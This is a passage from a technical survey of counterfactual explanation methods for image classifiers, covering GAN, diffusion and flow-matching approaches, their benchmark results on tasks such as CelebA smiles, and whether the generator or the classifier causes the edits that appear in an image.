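Searching a low-dimensional latent space doesn't rule out adversarial changes either. REVISE searches this way, and Zaher and colleagues judged all of its displayed images to be adversarial examples.

### Progressive exaggeration

A GAN can also learn to produce counterfactuals directly. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) train one that lets the user choose what output the classifier should give, on a scale from "healthy" to "enlarged heart".

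They divide the classifier's output range into equal bins. With ten bins, an X-ray that the classifier rates at 0.25 belongs to the third, and asking for the eighth means asking for a version rated between 0.7 and 0.8. An encoder compresses the X-ray, and the generator receives the code together with the number of the requested bin. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator that sees an image along with its bin number. It pushes the generator towards images that look like the real ones in that bin.
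- The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the requested output and the actual one. For a request of 0.8, it is 0.19 if the classifier returns 0.5 and 0.03 if it returns 0.7.
- The reconstruction loss applies when the requested bin is the one the image is already in. It adds up the absolute pixel differences between the original and the result, which should be the same image.
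- The cycle loss applies after an edit. The generator has to turn the edited image back into the original, and any difference counts against it. This discourages it from discarding details that it will need for the return.

After training, generating counterfactuals for a new image takes one pass through the encoder and generator for each bin, with no search. But training requires the classifier's gradients as well as its outputs.

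Singla and colleagues compared their images with those from xGEM, an earlier method that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Their images had a lower (better) Fréchet inception distance than xGEM's, at 35.8 versus 106.3 for smiling faces and 58.1 versus 326.3 for chest X-rays. A face recognition network classified 85% of their smile counterfactuals as the same person, but none of xGEM's, which were blurry.

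The X-ray counterfactuals preserved much less of the person's identity than the smile counterfactuals did. The code for a counterfactual was closer to the code for its original image than to the code for anyone else's counterfactual in 88% of smile cases, but in only 27.9% of X-ray cases. This test is a little harsh because it treats several pictures of one person as pictures of different people. The generator preserved the size and shape of the lungs but struggled with breast anatomy and the shape of the collar bones. A viewer who compares an X-ray with its counterfactual will therefore see differences that are unrelated to the classifier's decision.

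Average heart size in the generated X-rays grew with the requested classifier output, as expected for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. But among images that the classifier rated above 0.9, average heart size differed between the generated and real X-rays (p < 0.01).

### StylEx

Progressive exaggeration changes every relevant feature at once. If the mouth, cheeks and eyes all move, the viewer can't tell which mattered. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx to change one feature at a time.

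StylEx is built on StyleGAN2, which generates an image through a series of layers. At each layer, numbers called style coordinates control how strongly various visual features appear. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls a single recognisable attribute, such as hair colour. But a StyleGAN trained in the usual way learns the features that are common in its training images, which may not include the ones a particular classifier uses.

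StylEx therefore uses the classifier when training the generator. An encoder turns an image x into a code, StylEx appends the classifier's output C(x), and the generator tries to redraw the image from both, producing x′. Besides the usual GAN losses, training uses a reconstruction loss and a classifier loss. The reconstruction loss combines the pixel difference, the LPIPS distance and the difference between the codes of x and x′. The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C(x′) and C(x), which penalises the generator for leaving out even a small detail if the omission changes the classifier's output.

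A procedure called AttFind then searches for coordinates that matter to the classifier. To explain "dog", it takes a set of images that the classifier labels "cat" and does the following:

1. It moves each style coordinate up and down in every image and records how much the "dog" score changes.
2. It averages the changes over the images, and discards any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
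3. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. It removes the images whose score rose by more than a threshold, since this coordinate already explains them, and repeats the search on the rest.

The removal step helps AttFind select more varied coordinates. Suppose there are four cat images. Coordinate A raises their "dog" scores by 3, 3, 0 and 0, coordinate B by 2.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, and coordinate C by 0, 0, 2 and 2. AttFind picks A first and removes the first two images, because A raises their scores by more than the threshold of 1. It then picks C, since B has no effect on the remaining two images, even though B has a larger average effect over all four.

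A user can explain a single image by viewing the effect of each selected coordinate separately. If no single coordinate changes the class, the program can combine several, adding the most effective remaining one each time until the class changes.

Lang and colleagues used 1,000 images to test how often changing up to ten coordinates changed the class. To see whether training the generator with the classifier helped, they also ran AttFind on a generator trained without it.

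| What the classifier distinguishes | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender of faces | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age of faces | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cats | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinas with and without diabetic macular oedema | 0.0% | 100% |

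Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas, where the signs of disease are small. Without it, the generator produced only healthy retinas. The figure for cats and dogs was low because the two animals differ in too many ways for ten coordinates to cover. With 40 coordinates, 94% of the images changed class.

People could also recognise what the coordinates did. In one test, participants saw animations of two coordinates and chose the one that matched an earlier example. They were right 93% of the time for cats and dogs, compared with 65% for coordinates picked by an existing method from a standard StyleGAN. Other participants described the top coordinate for perceived age in their own words, and all of them mentioned glasses. Wearing glasses does not change a person's age, and Lang and colleagues stress that their images show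 what changes the classifier's output, which may reflect a bias in its training.

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, give another reason to involve the classifier. They trained a GAN to turn digits into other digits without using the classifier they wanted to explain, and then randomized the classifier's weights. The GAN's images stayed the same, so they weren't specific to that classifier. Latent shift avoids this problem, even though its autoencoder is trained separately, because it takes the direction of the edit from the classifier's gradient.

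### Searching for several different counterfactuals

An auditor may learn nothing new from the first counterfactual a search finds. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call a counterfactual trivial if it changes the feature the classifier is supposed to detect, for example by adding a smile to get the answer "smiling". Their method, DiVE, searches for several counterfactuals together, adding a separate change to the image's latent code for each one. It penalises changes that miss the target output, alter the image or code too much, or point in similar directions.

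A smile may depend on several latent numbers, so counterfactuals that change different numbers can still all alter the smile. The most developed version of DiVE therefore uses gradients to estimate which numbers influence the classifier together, sorts them into groups and lets each counterfactual change only one group. If all the numbers that control the smile are in one group, the other counterfactuals have to change something else, such as hair colour.

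For a classifier of young and old faces, 51% of DiVE's counterfactuals were non-trivial, compared with 5% for progressive exaggeration. A counterfactual counts as non-trivial if a second classifier, trained on other data, disagrees with the first about it. Adversarial changes also cause this disagreement, so Hvilshøj and colleagues treat it as a failure, and some of the 51% may be adversarial.

Another experiment tested whether the methods reveal a known bias. The researchers trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not. By their estimate of the bias, 75% of the counterfactuals for "smiling" should have changed the person's gender. DiVE changed it in 22%, progressive exaggeration in 12%, and xGEM with DiVE's type of autoencoder in 29%. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that DiVE detects bias better than progressive exaggeration. It did here, but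 an auditor relying on any of the three methods would have greatly underestimated the bias.

DiVE depends on a disentangled latent space, in which each number controls one visible feature. In an entangled space, a single number might change both the smile and the lipstick, so the viewer couldn't tell which one affected the classifier. DiVE uses a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty against entanglement. Giving xGEM the same kind of autoencoder raised its share of non-trivial counterfactuals from 19% to 35%, although it still changed nearly seven facial attributes per image. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that DiVE could not produce sparse explanations with a heavily entangled generator. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, address entanglement by learning a dictionary of separate directions in the features of a large pretrained vision model.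 They then edit the features along one of these directions and decode the result into an image.

### Using ready-made generators

Each new kind of image needs a generator that can produce it, and StylEx also trains a new generator for each classifier. Goldwasser and Hooker's method, Counterfactual Attacks, reduces this training by using existing generators. It encodes the image and repeatedly moves the code in the direction that raises the target score, stopping when the score is high enough. Unlike latent shift, it recalculates the gradient as it goes, so the direction can change when the classifier's response does.

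The method can also estimate how much each feature differs between the original image and its counterfactual, using a separate set of images with descriptions of their features. Averaging these estimates over many images shows which features generally change when the class changes.

If no suitable generator exists, someone has to train one. An existing generator may reconstruct an image badly, in which case the search for a counterfactual starts from an image that already differs from the original.

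### Editing the code under a mask

Changing an autoencoder's code can alter parts of the image that have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, a CVPR 2026 workshop paper, limits the edit to one part of the code. The code is a grid that follows the layout of the image, so masking part of the grid protects the corresponding part of the image.

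The program first edits the whole code for up to 25 steps, or until the class changes, and adds up the gradients at each position. The positions with the largest totals, after smoothing, form the mask. The program then makes the actual edit inside the mask, for up to 500 steps, and stops when the classifier returns the target class.

The researchers tested the parts of the method on 100 photographs of zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). They edited either the pixels or the code and compared their mask with one from integrated gradients, an established attribution method.

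| What the program edits | Mask | FID (lower is better) | COUT (higher is better) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 82.7 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Pixels | Integrated gradients | 26.8 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Latent code | None | 70.1 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Latent code | Integrated gradients | 60.2 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Latent code | Summed latent gradients | 48.6 | 0.81 | 99% |

Editing the code instead of the pixels, without a mask, helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from adding the right mask, since the integrated-gradients mask left COUT no better than before. But a mask alone was not enough, because with the integrated-gradients mask, editing pixels gave a COUT of 0.07, compared with 0.53 for editing the code. The researchers did not try their own mask on pixels, so we can't fully separate the two effects from the table.

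The masked pixel edits also show that FID can be misleading. They have by far the best FID, probably because the photographs hardly changed, but their COUT is close to zero, so the largest pixel changes contributed little to the change of class.

A mask favours explanations that fit in one place, so it suits a zebra's stripes better than a change in lighting or in the overall shape of a heart. The method also produces less realistic faces than competing diffusion-based methods. For smiles on CelebA, its FID was 9.8 and DiME's was 3.2, although its COUT was higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.53.

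## Generating counterfactuals with diffusion and flow models

An autoencoder has to compress the whole image before editing it, and may lose a detail that the classifier uses. A diffusion model can start from the original image with some noise mixed in. Moderate noise hides fine detail but leaves large shapes visible, so the model redraws only the detail. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced the first method of this kind, DiME. Its counterfactuals for "smile" on CelebA faces had an FID less than a tenth that of progressive exaggeration.

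### Adding noise, then removing it under guidance

Most of the later methods follow the same recipe. The program first mixes the image x with random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t controls how much of the original image remains at step t, and it falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. If ᾱ_t is 0.64, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. A pixel with the value 0.5 and a noise value of 1 becomes 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The program stops adding noise at a chosen step τ, well before the image has disappeared.

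It then works back from τ to 0. At each step, the diffusion model takes the noisy image z_t and predicts the mean μ and variance Σ of a slightly less noisy one. Without guidance, the program would draw the next image from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. To steer towards the target class, it shifts the mean:

z_{t−1} ~ N( μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) · ∇L, Σ(z_t) )

L is a loss that is high when the classifier gives the target class a low score, and it usually includes a penalty for distance from the original. These are the same two terms as in the 2017 formula, but here the generator makes a correction after every small move.

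The reason for adding the two influences comes from Bayes' rule. If y is the target class, then

∇ log p(z_t | y) = ∇ log p(z_t) + ∇ log p(y | z_t)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which is the direction that makes the noisy image more typical of real images at that noise level. The classifier must supply the second, which is the direction that makes the target class more probable.

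The choice of τ sets how far the result can move from the original. DiME's model takes 200 steps to make a face from pure noise. When Jeanneret and colleagues started from step 50, 92.4% of the images reached the target class, compared with 97.9% from step 60 and 99.7% from step 70. But the average pixel change grew from 0.041 to 0.048, and FID worsened from 20.2 to 23.2. The small sample they used for this test raises FID. They chose step 60.

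### The classifier has never seen noise

The second term in Bayes' rule is a problem because it requires the classifier's prediction for a noisy image. Earlier guided diffusion methods used a classifier trained specially on noisy images, but that doesn't help explain an existing classifier trained only on clean ones.

Jeanneret and colleagues found that adding noise to images of faces and removing it without guidance changed the predicted class of 8.6% of them. Guidance from the classifier's gradient at the noisy image raised this to only 19.7%. Using the gradient at the original image throughout raised it to 70.0%, although that gradient doesn't account for changes already made to the image.

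DiME reached 97.9% by giving the classifier a fully denoised image at every guided step. Before each step, the program copies the noisy image and removes all the noise from the copy without guidance. With τ = 60, this takes 60 guided steps and 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770 unguided ones. The total of 1,830 is consistent with the paper's figure of about 1,800 model runs per explanation.

The program still has to convert the gradient at the clean image x_t into a gradient at the noisy image z_t. Doing this exactly would mean tracing the calculation back through dozens of runs of the network, which takes too much memory. DiME instead rearranges the noising formula and treats the noise as fixed, which gives

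∇L at z_t = (1/√ᾱ_t) · ∇L at x_t

This leaves out how the denoising would change with a different input. DiME also tries three weights for the classification loss, 8, 10 and 15, and keeps the first that works. A weight of 8 was enough for 80.1% of the faces. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that too strong a gradient adds noise the diffusion model can't recognise, and that the resulting artefacts may happen to influence the classifier.

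### Estimating the clean image in one step

FastDiME, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2024 for work on shortcuts, replaces the repeated denoising with a single estimate:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

This is the noising formula solved for the image, with the network's prediction ε̂ in place of the true noise. For the pixel above, a prediction of 0.9 instead of 1 gives (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575, which is close to the true value of 0.5. At a noise level where ᾱ_t is only 0.04, the same error of 0.1 would shift the estimate by about 0.49. The estimate is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is least reliable at the start, when the program makes the large changes.

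Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, tested this shortcut by putting the one-step estimate into DiME and changing nothing else. The flip rate for "smile" fell from 97.2% to 55.2%, and FID rose from 3.2 to 95.8. FastDiME, which also uses a mask based on pixel differences from the original to limit where the image may change, had a flip rate of 99.0% and an FID of 4.2.

### Attacking through the diffusion model

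ACE, the method of Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but places a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. Let F(x′) be the image x′ after the program has added a little noise and removed it again. ACE looks for the x′ that minimises

L_class(F(x′); y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

where y′ is the target class and d is the L1 or L2 distance. Denoising tends to remove faint, fine-grained patterns, so the attack has to find a change that survives it. ACE does trace the gradient back through the denoising, which is affordable because F uses only 5 steps out of 50. An explanation takes about 500 runs of the diffusion model, and ACE is 3.6 times as fast as DiME.

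Denoising can also alter features irrelevant to the decision, such as a hairstyle. In a second stage, the program marks the pixels that changed most, enlarges the marked areas slightly and repeats the last part of the denoising. At each step, it takes the marked areas from the edited image and everything else from a copy of the original with the same amount of noise added. The final image is identical to the original outside the marked areas. For "smile", this second stage reduced the average number of changed facial attributes from 3.48 to 2.94.

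Jeanneret and colleagues then tested some of the explanations on real people. In many of the "young" to "old" counterfactuals, the person had started to frown, and those for "smile" suggested that high cheekbones and red cheeks mattered. When the researchers photographed someone before and after frowning, the classifier's prediction changed from "young" to "old". It also classified a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling as smiling, and red make-up made it more confident. A few photographs can't show how common these errors are, but they are stronger evidence about the classifier than the generated images alone, because they were made without the diffusion model.

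### Borrowing the gradient of a robust classifier

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) presents DVCE, a method designed for ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. DVCE uses the one-step estimate and starts halfway through 200 noise steps. It scales the classifier's gradient and the distance gradient to fixed lengths, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers.

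Even with an estimate of the clean image, a standard classifier's gradient changed the predicted class but hardly changed the photographs, so the results resembled adversarial examples. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second, adversarially trained classifier. Let v be the gradient of the classifier being explained and w the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most a limit α, DVCE follows w. If the angle is larger, it follows the direction at angle α to v that is closest to w. Since α is less than 90 degrees, a small enough step in this direction still raises the target score of the classifier being explained.

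Even with that guarantee, the robust classifier can have a lot of influence. At the edge of a 60-degree cone, a step of length 1 moves cos 60° = 0.5 along v and sin 60° = 0.87 at right angles to it, towards w. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* measured the angles between v and w while DVCE altered 100 images and found that 97.73% of the angles exceeded 60 degrees. It concludes that DVCE's changes cannot be attributed to the target classifier alone. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, because the robust classifier contributes more to the step direction than the target classifier does.

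### Working in a latent space

The method in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, LDCE, adds and removes noise in the latent space of an autoencoder, which has far fewer values to process than the image. It also doesn't need a robust classifier. Many diffusion models can predict the noise with or without a class name or text description. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions gives the model's estimate of the direction in which the image would have to change to fit the description better. LDCE compares this direction with the classifier's gradient patch by patch and filters out gradients that don't align with it.

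The filter should remove much of the adversarial noise, but it may also hide a real fault in the classifier. If the classifier relies on a hospital marker that the generator doesn't associate with the disease, the two directions will disagree at the marker, which is where an auditor most needs to look.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) presents another latent method. It first selects small regions that are important to the classifier's decision, then masks the rest of the image during denoising. The mask removes the parts of the adversarial gradient that concern the background.

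### Letting only one region change

A realistic counterfactual can still be impossible to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The edit changed the jay's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. The paper's method, RCSB, changes only the pixels inside a region chosen beforehand.

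RCSB uses an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a generator that learns to fill in holes by training on pairs of images, one complete and one with a hole. The area around the hole stays clean throughout, so the classifier always has some proper context. Noise inside the hole still distorts the gradient, so Sobieski and colleagues added four corrections. They tested these on about 2,000 photographs, in the difficult case where the hole covers the entire animal.

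| Version (each adds to the one above) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Classifier's gradient at the noisy image | 46.4 |
| One-step estimate of the clean image | 27.5 |
| Gradients smoothed over successive steps | 23.1 |
| Gradients divided by the length of the first one | 20.2 |
| Start from the original content with noise, not an empty hole | 16.1 |

RCSB chooses the region automatically by computing an attribution map, adding up its values in small square cells and keeping the highest-scoring cells. When 10% of the image could change, RCSB flipped 94.7% of zebra and sorrel images to the other class, with an FID of 8.0. ACE with the L2 distance flipped 81.0%, with an FID of 67.7. Allowing 30% of the image to change raised RCSB's flip rate to 99.7% and its FID to 13.0.

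Users can also draw the region themselves. In one photograph of a cat, giving either the paws or the snout a tiger's colouring was enough to change the classifier's prediction to "tiger". Since nothing else in the image differs, the change of class must come from the edited region. Sobieski and colleagues say that this permits causal conclusions about the classifier. They are right about the location of the edit, but the viewer still has to work out which changes inside the region mattered. The researchers also concede that such edits don't show how interactions between objects influence the decision.

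In another experiment, they assigned regions to photographs at random, using freehand shapes that covered 10% to 20% of the image. RCSB still changed the class of 87.6% of the zebras and sorrels, and of about 97% of the images in two other pairs (cheetahs and cougars, and Egyptian and Persian cats). The researchers present this as proof of the method's versatility. It also suggests that changing the class by editing one region is weak evidence that the classifier relied on that region for its original answer. Many of the random shapes must have covered part of the animal, so the experiment doesn't show that any patch of background would work. Still, someone who edits a cat's paws should try a few other regions of the same size before drawing conclusions about paws.

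### Masks that move, and a fixed noise level

MaskDiME uses the classifier's gradient to choose which region to edit at each step. It selects the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients (10% for perceived age), changes only those, and resets the rest to the original image with the right amount of noise for that step. A second, smaller mask controls which changes appear in the clean image that the classifier receives. Guo and colleagues noticed that, with a single mask, the classifier's gradient faded as the image approached the target class, and the penalties for differing from the original outweighed it.

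The MaskDiME tests separate the effects of stronger guidance and masking. Making the guidance eight times as strong in the failed version, which had an FID of 95.8, caused all the images to change class, but FID was still 15.9 and the faces had visible artefacts. A fixed mask lowered FID to 4.2, and the moving mask lowered it to 0.71. Shrinking the second mask left FID at 0.71 but raised COUT from 0.81 to 0.87. MaskDiME needs no new training and is more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

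*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise level fixed instead of removing noise gradually. It mixes 60% of the image with 40% noise, then changes this noisy version up to 15 times. After each change, a separate generator predicts the clean image in one step. The generator is trained for this task, so its predictions are sharper than an ordinary diffusion model's one-step estimate. Because the changes accumulate in one noisy image, once a region is open to change, it stays open. The program stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 0.85.

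In tests on CelebA-HQ, a noise share of 20% gave a flip rate of 87.3% and an FID of 5.4. A share of 40% gave 99.9% and 2.0, and 80% gave 99.9% and 12.6. The images made with 20% noise were less realistic than those made with 40%, and less likely to flip the classifier's decision, perhaps because too little noise left the generator too little freedom to turn the classifier's gradient into a natural change.

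FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME took. But FiRe's generator has to be trained for each kind of image, while MaskDiME can use an existing diffusion model. For CelebA, this training took 20 hours on four graphics processors.

### Flow matching

Flow matching is another way to train a generator that turns noise into images. It connects each training image to a sample of noise by a straight line. If z is the image (or its latent code) and ε the noise, the point at time t is

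z_t = t · z + (1 − t) · ε

so t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 the finished image, the reverse of the numbering in diffusion models. A point that moves along this line has the constant velocity z − ε. The network sees z_t and t and learns to predict the velocity. Since lines from many different pairs pass close to the same point, it learns an average. To make a new image, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps.

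Suppose one number in the code is 1 and its noise value is −1. At t = 0.6 the point is at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and its velocity is 2. Moving at that velocity for the remaining time gives 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, the original value. Flow matching therefore provides a one-step estimate of the clean image, z_t + (1 − t)v, where v is the predicted velocity. LeapFactual (2025) uses a conditional form of flow matching to generate counterfactuals, and its method does not depend on the type of classifier.

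Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use the velocity to examine a conflict that earlier methods had left alone. The generator pulls the code towards a natural image and the classifier pulls it towards the target class, and the two may partly oppose each other. CLEAR splits the classifier's pull u into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it. If the parallel part points against v, CLEAR reduces it by the fraction

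β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

For example, let v be (2, 0) and u be (−1, 3). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.32, so β is 0.63. CLEAR keeps 37% of the opposing part and all of the rest, which turns u into (−0.37, 3).

On the "smile" task of CelebA-HQ, keeping the whole opposing part gave a flip rate of 99.7% and an FID of 4.5. Removing all of it gave 95.6% and 3.7, and CLEAR's compromise gave 99.6% and 2.2. CLEAR kept an average of between 83% and 89% of the opposing part on each of five tasks. The conflicts became more frequent but weaker towards the end of generation.

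CLEAR works in a latent space, so its autoencoder might damage details that the classifier uses. CLEAR therefore copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region, though the autoencoder can still lose details inside it. Without the copying step, FID rose from 2.2 to 3.5. CLEAR needs no new training and ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. Its FID of 2.2 is far better than LDCE's 13.6 on the same task and slightly worse than FiRe's 2.0.

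### Steering without the classifier's gradients

All the methods above need access to the classifier's internals to compute gradients, which may be impossible if a company offers the classifier only as an online service. TIME, a 2024 method from the group behind DiME and ACE, avoids this by using Stable Diffusion, a generator that takes text prompts. Such methods change the numerical code of the prompt instead of following the classifier's gradient. Techniques include textual inversion, which learns the code for a new "word" from example images, and prompt mixing, which combines different prompts while the image is being generated. Global Counterfactual Directions, also from 2024, searches the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder for directions that change the classifier's decision for images in general, not just for one.

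On CelebA-HQ, TIME flipped the classifier's prediction for 97.1% of images for "smile" and 89.9% for perceived age. For age, a face recognition network matched only 79.3% of TIME's counterfactuals to the original person, compared with 99.6% or more for ACE and RCSB. The lower figure isn't surprising, since TIME's prompt describes the whole image and no gradient identifies the pixels that affect the prediction.

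### Switches for concepts

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build a set of named switches into the generator. In the middle of its denoising network, their method, C-VCE, predicts the probability of each concept on a list, such as "smiling" or "young". To make a counterfactual, the user overrides one or more of these values and the network continues with the new ones. The program predicts the noise once with the override (ε_c) and once without it (ε₀), and then exaggerates the difference:

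ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε_c − w · ε₀

With w = 3, a prediction of 0.5 with the override and 0.4 without it becomes 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8. A mask based on a classifier's gradient limits this adjustment to the relevant region. Outside that region, the program uses the noise value that leads directly back to the original image.

On "smile", C-VCE had a slightly lower flip rate than a latent version of DVCE (97.9% against 99.8%) but changed the pixels less, with an average difference of 0.016 against 0.023. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of latent DVCE's, and some of the latent DVCE images had glowing teeth.

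Oueslati and colleagues also tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The latent DVCE changed the classifier's prediction in 74.8% of cases, often by pasting on hair that looked wrong, while C-VCE changed it in 1.3%. They count the low rate in C-VCE's favour because the method preserves the correlations in its training data. But it is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know what would make the classifier label such a face as bearded. C-VCE returned almost no counterfactuals because women with beards were rare in its generator's training data.

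### Results on one shared task

Many of these methods have results for the "smile" attribute on CelebA at 128 by 128 pixels. Guo and colleagues collected the results for earlier methods from the original papers and later publications, and Zeng and colleagues added those for FiRe.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | sFID (lower) | Attributes changed (lower) | Correlation difference (lower) | COUT (higher) | Flip rate (higher) |
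|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 3.72 | 2.30 | 0.53 | 97.2% |
| ACE, L1 | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 97.6% |
| ACE, L2 | 1.90 | 4.56 | 2.77 | 1.56 | 0.62 | 84.3% |
| FastDiME | 4.18 | 6.13 | 3.12 | 1.91 | 0.45 | 99.0% |
| RCSB | 2.98 | 4.79 | 2.24 | 2.78 | 0.87 | 99.8% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 3.29 | 2.78 | 2.41 | 0.87 | 100% |
| FiRe | 0.69 | 3.14 | 1.71 | 2.59 | 0.57 | 100% |

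No method has the best score in every column. RCSB changes fewer attributes than ACE and has a higher COUT, but its FID is more than twice that of ACE with the L1 distance. FiRe has the best FID but one of the lowest COUT values. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low COUT to early stopping, because FiRe stops raising the probability once the class has changed. Their test gives this explanation only limited support, since switching off early stopping on CelebA-HQ raised COUT from 0.62 to 0.66, while the COUT gap between FiRe and MaskDiME in the table is 0.30.

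Leaving pixels unchanged improves ordinary FID, which gives MaskDiME an advantage over DiME, because DiME redraws the entire face. MaskDiME's FID is 4.5 times better than DiME's, but its sFID is only 1.5 times better.

Some of the copied figures are also doubtful. The later tables list a flip rate of 97.6% for ACE in the L1 row, but the ACE paper reports 99.9% for a version with the same FID. For perceived age with the L2 distance, the later tables list 77.5%, but the ACE paper reports 99.4%. The later authors may have measured the rate differently or rerun ACE with other settings, but a reader who relied on their tables would think that ACE often fails.

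A smile is also an easy target, because it involves a small part of the face and there are only two classes. The methods rank differently on zebras and sorrels, where RCSB has an FID of 8.0, MaskDiME 32.5 and ACE with the L1 distance 84.5. DiME changed none of those photographs to the target class.

The table doesn't show whether the flips also work on a copy of the classifier. When Bender and colleagues ran that test on DiME, most of its flips failed. A method could therefore reach 100% in the last column even if the visible smile in its images had little to do with the classifier's new answer.

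## Whether the image shows the classifier or the generator

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dark-haired person "not blond". The counterfactual shows the same person with blond hair and blue eyes, and the classifier labels it "blond". The eyes may have changed because the classifier uses eye color, or only because the generator learned from photographs of faces that blue eyes often go with blond hair. The classifier's label did change, but it is unclear which of the visible changes caused it.

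### The objection, premise by premise

As an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. The image depends on the generator as well as on the classifier.
2. The generator adds changes that usually accompany the target class, whether or not the classifier responds to them.
3. A viewer who sees only the original and the counterfactual can't tell these additions from the changes the classifier needed.

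If all three hold, the image may mislead the viewer about what the classifier responds to. It is not always misleading, because the generator may happen to add features that the classifier uses.

Every method that uses an autoencoder, a GAN, a diffusion model or flow matching depends on its generator. The method in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) depends on it entirely, because it leaves out the classifier. He and Gori object that the usual methods let a classifier's shortcuts and errors into the image, which is the reverse of the objection here. Their method learns which features are common to two sets of images, such as those of healthy people and patients, and which are particular to one set. It then swaps only the particular ones. The result may show a lot about how the two groups differ, but it can't explain any classifier.

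Methods without a generator don't depend on the first premise, but some of them have a similar problem. Copying a cell from a distractor image copies everything in it, so a cormorant's beak may come with a patch of the sea behind it. Kelly and colleagues' brightened rectangles and direct pixel searches add nothing of this kind, though a direct search is more likely to add noise that means nothing to the viewer.

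How much a generator adds to an image depends on how it receives the target. Progressive exaggeration trains its generator to produce typical images for each level of the classifier's output, so any feature common at that level can appear in the image. According to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, methods that only limit the overall size of the change often introduce colour shifts, distorted shapes and spurious attributes. ACE and RCSB reduce the problem by using masks, which leave every pixel outside the edited region unchanged. Inside that region, the generator can still make changes beyond those needed to change the classifier's output.

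The third premise holds for a single pair of images, but a method can show the viewer more than one pair. StylEx shows the effect of changing one style coordinate at a time, which separates the changes as long as each coordinate controls only one feature.

### Testing one change at a time

Let the target class be "smiling", and suppose the counterfactual changes the mouth (A) and adds lipstick (B). Together they raise the target probability from 0.1 to 0.9. To find out which change mattered, one makes two more images, one with only the new mouth and one with only the lipstick, and runs the classifier on both. These are four possible outcomes:

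| Original | A only | B only | A and B | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | The classifier needed only the mouth |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | It needed both |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Either was enough |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Both contributed, but their shares are unclear |

In the first row, the lipstick did not affect the classifier's output, with or without the new mouth. Adding it did not help the search, so it came from the generator.

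If the classifier needed both the smile and the lipstick, the test no longer shows where the lipstick came from. The generator may have added it because lipstick often goes with smiles, and the classifier may then have responded to it. A change can therefore come from the generator and also affect the classifier.

The last row doesn't even clearly measure how much each change mattered, because the amounts depend on the order. If the mouth changes first, it adds 0.4 and the lipstick adds another 0.4. If the lipstick changes first, it adds 0.2 and the mouth adds 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives 0.5 for the mouth and 0.3 for the lipstick, but averaging is only one convention for dividing the credit, and another would give different numbers.

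In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) calculate related scores for how necessary and how sufficient a facial attribute is for the classifier's answer. The scores apply to the classifier as a whole, so they could hide a case in which lipstick matters only on certain faces.

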